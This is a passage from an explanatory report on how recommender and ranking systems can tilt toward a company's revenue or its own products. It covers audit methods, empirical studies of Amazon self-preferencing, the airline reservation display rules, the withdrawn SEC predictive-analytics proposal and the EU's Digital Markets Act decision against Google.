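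Haupt proposes a simpler screen for platforms that sell their own products. The platform publishes a limit on how strongly a feature may correlate with ownership. Features above the limit can be used to predict sales but not directly in the ranking rule. Like Sharma's test, this screen checks one feature at a time. Each of the twenty weak flags in the earlier example has a correlation of only 0.2 with margin, so all would pass a limit of 0.3.

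### Comparing the ranking with one trained on user outcomes

To test for bias toward the deployer, an auditor can train a second ranker on the same features but with labels that measure only user value, such as ratings after a purchase. The auditor then checks whether high-revenue items place higher in the deployer's ranking than in the second ranker's.

In the shop, the second ranker would give fast delivery a weight of 0.3, compared with 1.01 in the deployer's model. The average advantage of high-margin items would therefore be about 0.5 points larger in the deployer's ranking. If the two rankers use different scales, the auditor can compare positions instead of scores.

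This comparison can detect bias from any source, including a launch test that counts profit, as Amazon's did. But the auditor needs to train the second ranker on ratings, or on purchases from randomly ordered lists, because training it on purchases from a biased list would give it the same bias.

### Retraining with shuffled commissions

An auditor with access to the training system can also test whether training itself uses revenue. The auditor shuffles the commissions among the items, recalculates every reward, weight and label that depends on them, and retrains the model. If training ignores revenue, the new ranking should differ from the old one only as much as the rankings from two ordinary training runs differ from each other. The auditor can measure that difference by retraining a few times with the real commissions.

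Suppose the shop's target includes margin with λ = 1. After a shuffle, margin is unrelated to delivery speed, so the weight of the delivery flag falls from 1.01 to about 0.3. The average advantage of the items that really have high margins falls from 0.705 to 0.21, and the difference of 0.495 is the tilt that training had added. In a shop of 200 items, chance would typically change the flag's weight by about 0.07 in a single shuffle, so the auditor should average the results of several shuffles.

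This test misses some kinds of bias. Shuffling doesn't change the old clicks and bookings, so it can't reveal bias that earlier rankings introduced into the logs. A model trained on order value would also pass, because order value contains no commission figure. A deployer could detect more bias by changing the real commissions of randomly chosen hotels for some months and training on the new data, but that costs money and requires the hotels' agreement.

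### Whether promoted items satisfy users less

The most direct evidence comes from users. The auditor finds searches in which the deployer's ranking puts a high-commission hotel first but the ranking trained on user outcomes puts a different one first. The site then shows each ranking to a random half of the travellers who make those searches and compares the two groups' ratings of their stays.

The comparison has to cover only the searches where the rankings disagree. Suppose high-commission hotels come first in 500 of 1,000 searches. In 400 of these, they belong in first place, and guests rate them 4.5 on average. In the other 100, guests rate them 4.0 on average but would have rated the hotels they displaced 4.3. The average for all 500 is 4.4. If the low-commission hotels that come first in the remaining searches average 4.3, the high-commission hotels look better overall, although each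 swap lowers the guest rating by 0.3 points on average.

If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, about 175 ratings for each version give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. Detecting a smaller difference of 0.1 points with the same probability takes about 1,600 ratings per version. That requires even more bookings, because travellers don't rate every booking.

Reimers and Waldfogel describe an outcome test that needs no new experiment. It compares the sales of products that the platform placed at the same rank. If the platform's own products sell less than others at that rank, the platform ranked them higher than their appeal to buyers justified. The researcher doesn't have to know why buyers like a product, because sales already reflect its appeal.

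The more common method controls for visible features. It estimates the rank that a product's price, reviews and other features would predict, and treats any extra advantage of the platform's products as bias. Reimers and Waldfogel compared this method with the outcome test in simulated markets where the platform's products could have hidden strengths or weaknesses. The outcome test was right in 98% of cases, and its errors were failures to detect small biases. The method with controls was right in 78% of cases overall, but in only 13% of the cases where there was no bias.

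On real data, the methods can disagree even about the direction of the bias:

| Products | Rank, after controlling for visible features | Success at the same rank |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own Kindle books | 24% better | 50% fewer sales |
| Chain hotels on Expedia | 0.7 positions worse | 0.8 points more likely to lead to a booking |
| Major-label songs on Spotify | 1.2 positions better | 44% more streams |

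For Kindle books, both results point to favouritism toward Amazon. The data cover 76 days of Amazon's daily deals in 2022, with about 50 books a day. In the researchers' model, removing the bias would move Amazon's books from an average position of 17.5 to 41.1. However, the sales figures are estimates and may count books borrowed through Amazon's subscription service differently from books sold. For major-label songs, the method with controls suggests that Spotify favoured them, but their success at the same rank suggests that Spotify placed them too low.

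The outcome test assumes that a better rank raises sales equally for both kinds of product.

### Why auditors need the data that the model doesn't get

Nearly all of these tests require someone to know what the deployer earns from each item, or at least which items it owns. Erasing this information from all the deployer's systems would make any bias harder to find but wouldn't remove it. The deployer can instead keep the revenue figures in a separate table that the ranking system can't read, and let auditors match the figures to the items after the model has scored them.

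Haupt's proposed audit log also records whether the platform owns each item. Haupt suggests randomising the lists for about 0.01% of traffic, which would be 1,000 lists a day on a site with 10 million daily searches.

### Audits of Amazon from outside

Outside researchers rarely know a company's commissions or margins, so most study whether its recommender favors products the company owns. Amazon is a convenient case because it sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside competing products.

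Dash and colleagues collected recommendations from the pages of 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries on Amazon's Indian site. Each page had an organic list, based on what other customers had viewed, and a sponsored list. For backpacks, the data contained 375,104 organic and 576,349 sponsored recommendations. The researchers turned each kind of list into a network by linking every product to the products recommended on its page. They found significantly more bias toward Amazon's own brands in the sponsored lists on all four of their measures, including one for ranking and one for exposure.

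The comparison relies on the organic lists being unbiased. If earlier promotion had already raised Amazon's brands in those lists, the comparison would understate the bias. It is also unclear whether Amazon's brands paid for their sponsored places. Amazon told the US Congress that it decides how to use such space based on many factors, mainly what customers will find helpful.

Search results give a better view of the ranking itself. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record what 184 American shoppers saw across 3,019 searches and 228,281 results. Amazon's brands appeared 6.2 positions higher than other products in the same search, partly because they were cheaper and had more reviews. After controlling for price, reviews, delivery and how well the product matched the search, the advantage was 3.8 positions. In the same analysis,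 the advantage for sponsored products was about 6.6 positions.

Well-known brands such as Duracell and Ziploc had no detectable advantage, so brand recognition is less likely to explain the result. But the researchers could not see how often shoppers clicked on or bought each product, and they acknowledge that these rates might justify the higher positions.

The largest of these audits, *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024), covers over 8 million results from weekly searches for 100 common terms on 22 national Amazon sites between June 2023 and March 2024. Amazon's products ranked 24 positions higher on average than other products with similar prices, star ratings, review counts, Prime delivery and sponsorship. Few of the 142 other brands in the comparison had an advantage that large.

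In September 2023, the European Union named Amazon a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how large platforms rank their own products. About two months later, during Waldfogel's data collection, Amazon's advantage fell abruptly from about 30 positions to 20, while the positions of other major brands stayed the same. The appeal of Amazon's products is unlikely to have changed so suddenly, so the fall is strong evidence that Amazon changed how it treated them. It doesn't prove that the earlier treatment was too generous, because Amazon could have moved its products lower than they deserved.

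The European law may not have been the only cause. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in the same month, partly over its search results, and the gap also shrank outside Europe. In a revised version, *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (2024), Waldfogel attributes about three quarters of the change to changes in which products appeared at all. Amazon's products became about 8 percentage points less likely to appear in the first three pages of results, even when they were still on sale. An audit that tracked only the positions of displayed products would have missed most of the change.

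Amazon reported in March 2024 that its ranking models don't consider whether a product is Amazon's own. This could be true despite the remaining gap of 20 positions, because other features could stand in for ownership, or shoppers could like Amazon's products for reasons that Waldfogel's data don't include.

### Quality that researchers can't see

Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, object that researchers can mistake such hidden quality for favouritism. They avoid this by comparing a product with itself over time. Several sellers often offer the same product on Amazon, and Amazon selects one of them as the default. If the product becomes easier to find on days when Amazon is the default seller, the product's quality can't be the reason.

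Researchers followed 2,276 products on Amazon's German, French and British sites for 242 days in 2020 and 2021. They measured each product's share of the site's unpaid search visibility, giving more weight to common search terms and to positions that people often click. The best-selling products were 11% to 39% more visible, depending on the country, when Amazon was the default seller. After controls for price, sales rank, reviews, delivery and the seller's rating, only one of eight samples showed a significant advantage for Amazon, which was 4.9% for best-selling products in France.

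A result near zero rules out a large bias only if the estimate is precise. For the best-sellers of all three countries together, the estimate was 1.6%, and the data are compatible with anything from about −4% to 8%, which rules out a large advantage. For batteries, with only 50 products, the estimate was 24%, and the range of −11% to 73% is too wide to rule out substantial favouritism.

A second analysis compared 749 Amazon Basics products with similar private-label products from other sellers. The Amazon Basics products were 46% to 50% less visible than expected from their features. Jürgensmeier and Skiera suggest that Amazon may make its own label less visible in unpaid results to avoid appearing to favour it. But these products had 2.9 times as much sponsored visibility as their rivals, which could offset their lower visibility. Under Haupt's definition, a platform that favours its own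 products in one part of the site fails the test, regardless of how it treats them elsewhere.

These findings don't directly contradict those of Farronato and colleagues or Waldfogel, because their data covered later years, mostly other countries, and sponsored as well as unpaid results. SISTRIX, the company that supplied the visibility data, reports that the *Journal of Marketing* has published the study.

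### Controls that hide the bias

Adding controls helps researchers avoid mistaking hidden quality for bias, but a control that is a proxy for revenue can hide real bias. In the invented shop, once the recommender no longer receives revenue data, items with the same delivery speed get the same score, so a researcher who controls for delivery speed finds no bias. A researcher who uses no controls finds an advantage of 0.705 points for high-margin items, but 0.21 of those points reflect what fast delivery is worth to shoppers. The true bias is the remaining 0.495 points.

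If ownership isn't an input to a model and a researcher controls for every input the model does use, the researcher will always find no effect of ownership. A test that changes a commission the model never receives has the same flaw.

All three studies of search results control for reviews and Prime delivery, and Jürgensmeier and Skiera also control for sales rank. But earlier promotion can raise both reviews and sales. Amazon Basics products had about 4.5 times as many reviews as their rivals. If past promotion brought in many of those reviews, the analysis would treat the resulting visibility as deserved and underestimate the favouritism. Leaving reviews out would also be a mistake, because they contain information about quality.

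Jürgensmeier and Skiera checked their results with an outcome test, which compares sales at the same visibility and doesn't control for reviews. They found no favouritism toward Amazon in any sample. That makes it less likely that the controls hid a large bias, though it doesn't rule out a small one.

### Recent studies and the missing comparison

*Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) examines whether shoppers would benefit if Amazon's products ranked lower. In an experiment, the researchers hid Amazon's brands from some shoppers on its American site, then used the results to build a model of demand. Shoppers who couldn't see the brands chose similar products and didn't search for longer. The researchers estimate that removing the brands would still reduce consumer welfare by 5.5%, because some shoppers prefer them, and that moving them down the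 results would not raise welfare either.

This suggests that at least part of the high placement reflects value to users. The finding about moving brands down comes from the model and concerns the average shopper, so some shoppers could still get worse results. One of the researchers, Andrey Fradkin, joined Amazon in August 2025. Farronato and colleagues say they finished the research and analysis before then.

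*The Power of the Badge* summarises an audit of more than 200,000 Amazon search results by Lill, Gallitz and colleagues (2026), who studied the "Amazon's Choice" label, not ownership.

None of these studies compares one recommender before and after a company withheld revenue data. Waldfogel's study comes closest, but outsiders don't know what Amazon changed in October 2023. The comparison of Facebook's two advertising tools measured the effect of withholding data about users, not revenue.

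A deployer could fill this gap with three rankers trained on the same logs. One would use revenue data and pursue the tilted target, one would pursue the same target without the data, and one would learn only from user outcomes. The deployer would show each to a random group of users and record the average position of high-revenue items. The fraction of the tilt that survives is then

(user-only position − position after withholding) / (user-only position − position with revenue data).

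If high-commission hotels averaged position 20 with revenue data, 26 without it and 32 in the user-only ranking, the result would be 6/12, meaning that half of the bias remained.

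## Legal rules that ban or neutralise the company's interest

In 1984, the US Civil Aeronautics Board tried a form of withholding when it barred airline-owned reservation systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights. The owners could still favour their own flights through their choice of other criteria. More recent rules for financial advisers and large online platforms cover more than the owner's identity, though the financial rule never took effect.

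### Airline displays

Travel agents used computer reservations systems to see available flights and book them. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997), travel agencies sold about 70% of airline tickets, and most agency offices each relied on a single system. Airlines owned all or most of each of the country's four systems. American Airlines' parent company controlled Sabre, the largest. United Air Lines and US Airways were the main owners of Galileo, which ran Apollo, the second largest.

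A screen showed about seven flights, and travel agents were most likely to book the first. That flight often suited the traveller best, but it also gained bookings just because it was listed first. Before the 1984 rule, every airline-owned system gave its owner's flights better positions.

The rule applied only to each system's main display, so some operators added secondary displays that favoured their systems' owners. The Department, which took over from the Board, got the operators to agree to stop this and banned such displays in 1992.

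Neutral-looking criteria were harder to deal with. A system could rank flights by departure time, elapsed time (the total length of a trip) or number of stops without considering airline names, and its owner could pick whichever criterion suited its route network. American once asked the Department to limit other systems' use of elapsed time. The Department pointed to internal documents that might explain the request, since ranking by elapsed time tended to put American's flights lower.

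The Department thought such choices did not necessarily harm travellers or competition. A criterion that suits the owner also helps other airlines with similar networks, and travellers may care about it too. In 1992 the Department doubted that there was a single best way to display flights. It rejected a proposal to make each system prove that its criteria met consumer demand, though airlines could still complain about particular displays.

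### Two complaints about Apollo

Frontier Airlines complained that Apollo listed on-line connections, in which both flights carry the same airline's code, ahead of interline connections, in which the codes differ. On routes from Denver, Frontier flew jets in competition with a commuter airline that flew turboprops under United's code. Passengers could connect to United's flights from either airline, but Apollo treated the commuter airline's connections as on-line and Frontier's as interline. Frontier said its connections appeared so far down the list that many agents never learned of them.

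The preference had some basis in what travellers want. Most prefer to stay with one airline, which usually coordinates its flights to shorten the wait between them. But a display that uses elapsed time already rewards a short wait, and Apollo's automatic preference could place on-line connections above others that arrived much earlier. In a search that Reno Air described, for flights from Newark to Reno after 12:30 p.m., Apollo listed seventeen on-line connections before one that combined an American flight with a Reno Air flight. That connection arrived earlier than all seventeen, and more than four hours earlier than nine of them. With seven lines to a screen, an agent would have found it on the third screen at best. An on-line connection was worth something to users, like the fast-delivery flag in the invented shop, but the ranking could give it more weight than it deserved.

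Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express complained about a different criterion, displacement time, which Apollo relied on heavily. Displacement time is the gap between the departure time a traveller requests and the time a flight leaves. If a traveller asks to leave at 9:00, a connecting service might leave at 9:05 and arrive at 14:05, while a one-stop flight with no change of plane leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 12:40. Ranking by displacement time puts the connection first because it leaves 5 minutes after the requested time rather than 40, although it arrives 85 minutes later than the one-stop flight.

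This helped United and US Airways, which sent most of their passengers through hubs. An airline with many possible connections is more likely to have a departure close to any requested time. Alaska and Midwest Express had no hub networks and depended more on single-plane flights. Alaska estimated that the displays could cost it $15 million a year, and Midwest Express estimated its loss at several million.

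The criterion also helped an airline that the Department did not list among Apollo's owners. For trips from Orange County to Seattle, Apollo gave a high position to an America West connection through Phoenix, although other airlines offered single-plane flights that most travellers would probably have preferred. An auditor who looked only for better treatment of United and US Airways could have missed the problem in this search.

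United defended the displays by arguing that departure time matters to travellers and that some connections are faster than some single-plane flights. The Department accepted that such connections existed, but replied that single-plane flights were generally faster and spared travellers missed connections and lost luggage. The main trade association of travel agents sided with the complainants, saying that its members should not have to search five screens for a better flight.

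The evidence shows that Apollo sometimes ranked worse flights first, but not how often. Most of the examples came from airlines that were losing bookings, and the Department used their revenue estimates but cautioned that they might be inaccurate. It also had too little information to estimate how much travellers would gain from new rules.

### The 1997 rules and their end

The Department adopted two rules in 1997. The first required each system to offer at least one display without a preference for on-line connections. This display had to be as useful as the system's others, but didn't have to be the one agents saw first. Sabre estimated that creating one would cost it $120,000. The second rule required every display that combined the airlines' schedules either to use elapsed time as a significant factor in selecting flights or to rank single-plane flights above connections.

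The Department deferred a broader rule that would have required all ranking criteria to be rationally related to consumer preferences. It had planned to act only if a display was both likely to mislead many travellers by listing much worse services first and based on criteria that seemed designed to help the system's owners. A system could have defended itself by showing that its criteria matched what a substantial share of travellers wanted. Several systems and airlines called the proposal too vague, including Midwest Express, whose complaint had helped prompt it.

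The final version of the rules, still printed in the Code of Federal Regulations in *Display of information* (2008), barred systems from using factors "directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity". The word "indirectly" could be read as a ban on proxies, but the same section allowed any service criteria that didn't reflect carrier identity, as long as the system applied them consistently to all airlines and markets. Displacement time seems to qualify even when it favours the system's owner. The preference for on-line connections is more doubtful because it depends on whether two flights carry the same airline's code, though it treats every airline's code alike. The Department dealt with both criteria through separate rules.

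Most of the rules expired on 31 January 2004. In *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004), the Department of Transportation explained that US airlines had sold their shares in the systems and were selling more tickets on their own websites. The ban on display bias lasted until 31 July because the Department thought that systems might otherwise start to bias their displays at once. A system without an airline owner could still sell better positions to airlines, much as hotel sites sell boosts.

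People wrote these rankings by hand, which made them easier to regulate than a learned recommender. The rules entitled anyone who asked to see a system's criteria, their weights and the specifications its programmers used, but a neural network has no comparable list. The owner of a learned recommender also doesn't need to search for a criterion that favours the company, because training will find one if revenue counts toward the reward. The airline case therefore shows that owners could benefit from neutral-looking criteria, but not how large the effect would be in a trained model.

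### The SEC's proposal on predictive analytics

In July 2023, the SEC proposed rules for brokers and investment advisers that use algorithms to influence what their clients do. The vote was 3–2, according to the legal news site JD Supra. In his *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, SEC chair Gary Gensler argued that a conflict can arise if the function an app optimizes includes the firm's interest as well as the investor's.

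Under the SEC's full proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), a conflict existed whenever the technology took the firm's interest into account, directly or indirectly and with any weight. A list of retirement accounts ranked partly by the firm's revenue would count. So would prompts that encouraged customers to trade more, if more trading raised the firm's profit. The proposal covered simple financial models in spreadsheets as well as neural networks.

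A firm had to test for conflicts and determine whether any of them placed its interest ahead of investors' interests. It had to change something only if one did. For example, an adviser's model could include the fee the adviser would earn from an investment, as long as clients did no worse than they would have without that information. If the model rejected good investments because the fee was too low, the adviser would have to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect.

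Eliminating a conflict could mean ending the payments that caused it or removing the firm's interest from the data. The SEC gave an example of a strict form of withholding, in which a firm whose robo-adviser steered clients toward the firm's own funds could remove any data that would let the robo-adviser identify those funds. The equivalent on a hotel site would be to remove anything that reveals the commission, including each hotel's identity. The SEC added that replacing a factor that favoured the firm with a proxy for that factor did not solve the problem.

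To neutralize a conflict, a firm could keep the data and give more weight to the investor's interests. Suppose an outside fund is worth 70 points to a client and the firm's own fund is worth 66, but revenue adds 5 points to the own fund's score. The own fund wins by 71 to 70. If the firm doubles the weight on value to the client, the outside fund wins by 140 to 137. But if the own fund were worth 68, it would still win, by 141 to 140, although it is the worse choice. Multiplying the weight on user value by k gives the score

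kU + λR = k × (U + (λ/k)R),

so the order is the same as if the firm had divided λ by k. A larger counterweight protects clients in closer cases, but never brings λ to zero. The SEC also described a stricter version, in which other factors always outweigh the firm's interest so that it can't affect the outcome.

### Inputs and opaque models

The proposal also dealt with data unrelated to revenue. The SEC (2023) described an algorithm that uses outdated, higher costs for other firms' funds and current, lower costs for identical funds from its own firm. The algorithm would favour its own firm's funds even if nobody intended this. Withholding revenue data would not remove this bias, because it comes from the cost figures.

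Firms that could not fully explain a model could keep using it only if they met all the requirements. The SEC suggested building in features that explain the model's output, limiting who could use it, and testing it with and without particular data. A firm that still couldn't tell whether a model put the firm's interest first was generally expected to assume that it did and correct for this. The requirements also applied to models bought from another company.

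However, comparing a model with and without revenue data can falsely reassure the firm. If the firm rewards the model for revenue and the model can identify each fund, deleting the revenue column may not change the recommendations, and the firm might conclude that revenue had no influence. The SEC also recommended testing whether other factors act as proxies, but that test has the same weakness if the firm removes the factors one at a time. Retraining the model without the reward for revenue would be a better test.

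The proposal may also have left a gap for launch tests. In a footnote, the SEC said that the rules would not apply merely because a firm considered its own interests when deciding whether to deploy a technology, for instance by weighing its benefit against its cost. A firm that chose between two finished models by comparing their profits could have argued that neither model took the firm's interests into account. The SEC could have replied that the models did so indirectly.

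The definition also left out the interests of affiliated companies, though it covered those of the firm and of individuals associated with it. In the Schwab case, the cash in clients' portfolios had gone to an affiliated bank. The SEC cited that case when it asked whether to widen the definition.

### Objections and withdrawal

Ceresney, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, objected in their memorandum *SEC Proposes Rule to Eliminate or Neutralize Conflicts* that the proposal was too broad and vague. They thought it could cover almost any analysis a firm used in communicating with investors, even ordinary advertising. They also pointed out that its definition of "conflict of interest" required only that the firm considered its own interest, not that an actual conflict existed.

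The SEC had anticipated that last point. When a model uses thousands of factors, a firm may be unable to tell which ones harm investors until it has tested them. The SEC therefore wanted a wide definition for deciding what firms must test and a narrower one for deciding when they must act. This answers the objection about wording, but the objection about cost remains because firms would still have had to examine many harmless tools.

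Ceresney and colleagues also noted that the SEC gave no specific guidance on when a firm puts its own interest ahead of the investor's. The lack of guidance matters most when two investments are nearly equal, which is also when a small λ has its effect.

Their other main objection was that the proposal abandoned disclosure. Under existing law, they argued, an adviser can often deal with a conflict by explaining it to the client and getting the client's consent. The SEC had anticipated this objection, saying that an accurate explanation of a complex model could be long, technical and constantly changing. In the experiment with sponsored e-books, labels and warnings did little to reduce the chatbot's influence. This gives the SEC some support, although choosing a book is very different from choosing an investment.

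On 12 June 2025, the SEC withdrew this proposal and 13 others (Swan and Appelman, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, 2025). In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the agency said it did not intend to issue a final rule and would need a new proposal to take up the subject again. Firms therefore never had to show they could meet the standard.

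### Article 6(5) and Amazon's account of its ranking

Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. It also requires them to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to the ranking. The ban applies regardless of what data the ranking uses.

The rule against a company favouring its own products covers ownership more clearly than other sources of revenue. If a hotel site promoted hotels that paid a higher commission, it would not be favouring its own products unless it owned the hotels. The requirement of fair conditions might still apply, but it is less definite.

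In its *DMA Compliance Report* (March 2026), Amazon says that its search ranking uses no inputs that distinguish its own products, its brands, or products whose sellers pay for its fulfilment service from other products. The inputs include how often customers have bought a product and its title, price and description. Amazon says that this explanation is also relevant when Rufus, its AI shopping assistant, recommends products from the store.

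Even if the statement is true, the recommender could still be biased. Titles often contain a brand name, so a model that takes them as input could identify many Amazon Basics products, and purchase counts can reflect earlier promotion. The company says it aims to maximize customer satisfaction, but its description of the ranking doesn't cover the metrics in its launch tests, which in 2019 included long-term profitability.

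Amazon's brands can also appear on the search page outside the ranked results. Amazon calculates a value for showing one of its own products in an advertising slot, without entering the product in the auction, and shows it if that value exceeds the valuation of the winning advertisement. If Amazon valued a placement at 50 cents and the winning advertisement was valued at 40 cents, Amazon's product would get the slot, labelled "Featured from Amazon brands". This requires information about ownership. The description gives no formula for the value, so a reader can't tell how much of it reflects benefit to shoppers and how much reflects Amazon's profit.

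Amazon says it needed no new measures to comply with Article 6(5), because it doesn't favour its own products. That is hard to reconcile with the drop Waldfogel found soon after the EU named Amazon a gatekeeper, unless Amazon changed its ranking for another reason. Amazon also mentions commitments it made to the European Commission in 2022, which it designed with Article 6(5) in mind. These cover, among other things, how Amazon chooses the default offer when several merchants sell the same product. Amazon scores the offers on attributes such as price and delivery speed, and says it uses the same calculation for every merchant.

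### The decision against Google

On 23 July 2026, the European Commission found in its *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) that Google Search breaches Article 6(5) by favouring its parent company Alphabet's services in its rankings, including those for comparing products and for finding flights, trains and lodging. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, reports a fine of €460 million, or 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover. The Commission dated the breach to March 2024. The finding does not cover AI Overviews, the answers that Google generates above some search results.

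The fine for search was part of a €890 million total. The rest was for restrictions on developers in the Google Play store, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*. The Commission acted despite the prospect of new American tariffs, according to the Euronews headline *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026).

The decision shows that the Commission will enforce Article 6(5), but it isn't evidence about Amazon's ranking. It also suggests that a company's promise about what data its ranking uses is a weak defence. As worded, Article 6(5) can be broken by a company that treats its own services better, even if its ranking formula has no field for ownership.

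### What each rule regulates

The rules differ in which part of a ranking they control, and so in what they leave open.

| Rule | What it regulates | How a company could still favour itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 ban on carrier identity | One input | Choose criteria that suit its own flights |
| 1997 airline rules | Particular criteria | Choose a criterion that the rules don't mention |
| Deferred consumer-preference rule | All criteria, judged by what travellers want | Choose the most profitable of several popular criteria |
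| SEC proposal, withdrawn | Inputs and objectives, judged by the result for investors | Perhaps choose between finished models by their profits |
| Article 6(5) | Treatment of the company's own products | Favour outside products that pay it more |

A rule that bans an input is the easiest kind to check, but it leaves the most room for other inputs to substitute for the banned one. The 1997 rules dealt with two such substitutes, but only after airlines had complained about them. In a machine-learned recommender with hundreds of features, a regulator would have to find the harmful combinations of features itself, and these could change with every training run.

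Rules about outcomes cover more of the ways bias can enter, but someone has to decide what a fair outcome would be. Critics of the consumer-preference rule and critics of the SEC's proposal complained that this standard was unclear. Article 6(5) raises the same difficulty because a regulator must decide which outside products are similar enough to deserve the same treatment.

A rule about objectives would fall between these approaches. It would require λ to be zero everywhere the company chooses what to reward, including the training code and the launch tests. A regulator could check this from records, without working out the ideal ranking. But clicks recorded before the rule took effect could still favour products the company had promoted, so the regulator would also need to examine the labels. The SEC's proposal came closest to this, although it allowed a firm to keep its own interest in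 the objective if investors were no worse off.

All of these rules also take time to enforce. The Department questioned Apollo's displays in August 1994, and the rules that followed took effect in February 1998. The Commission's decision against Google came about 28 months after the breach began. A company that retrains its recommender every month would have released about 28 versions in that time, so an order against one criterion could apply to a model no longer in use.
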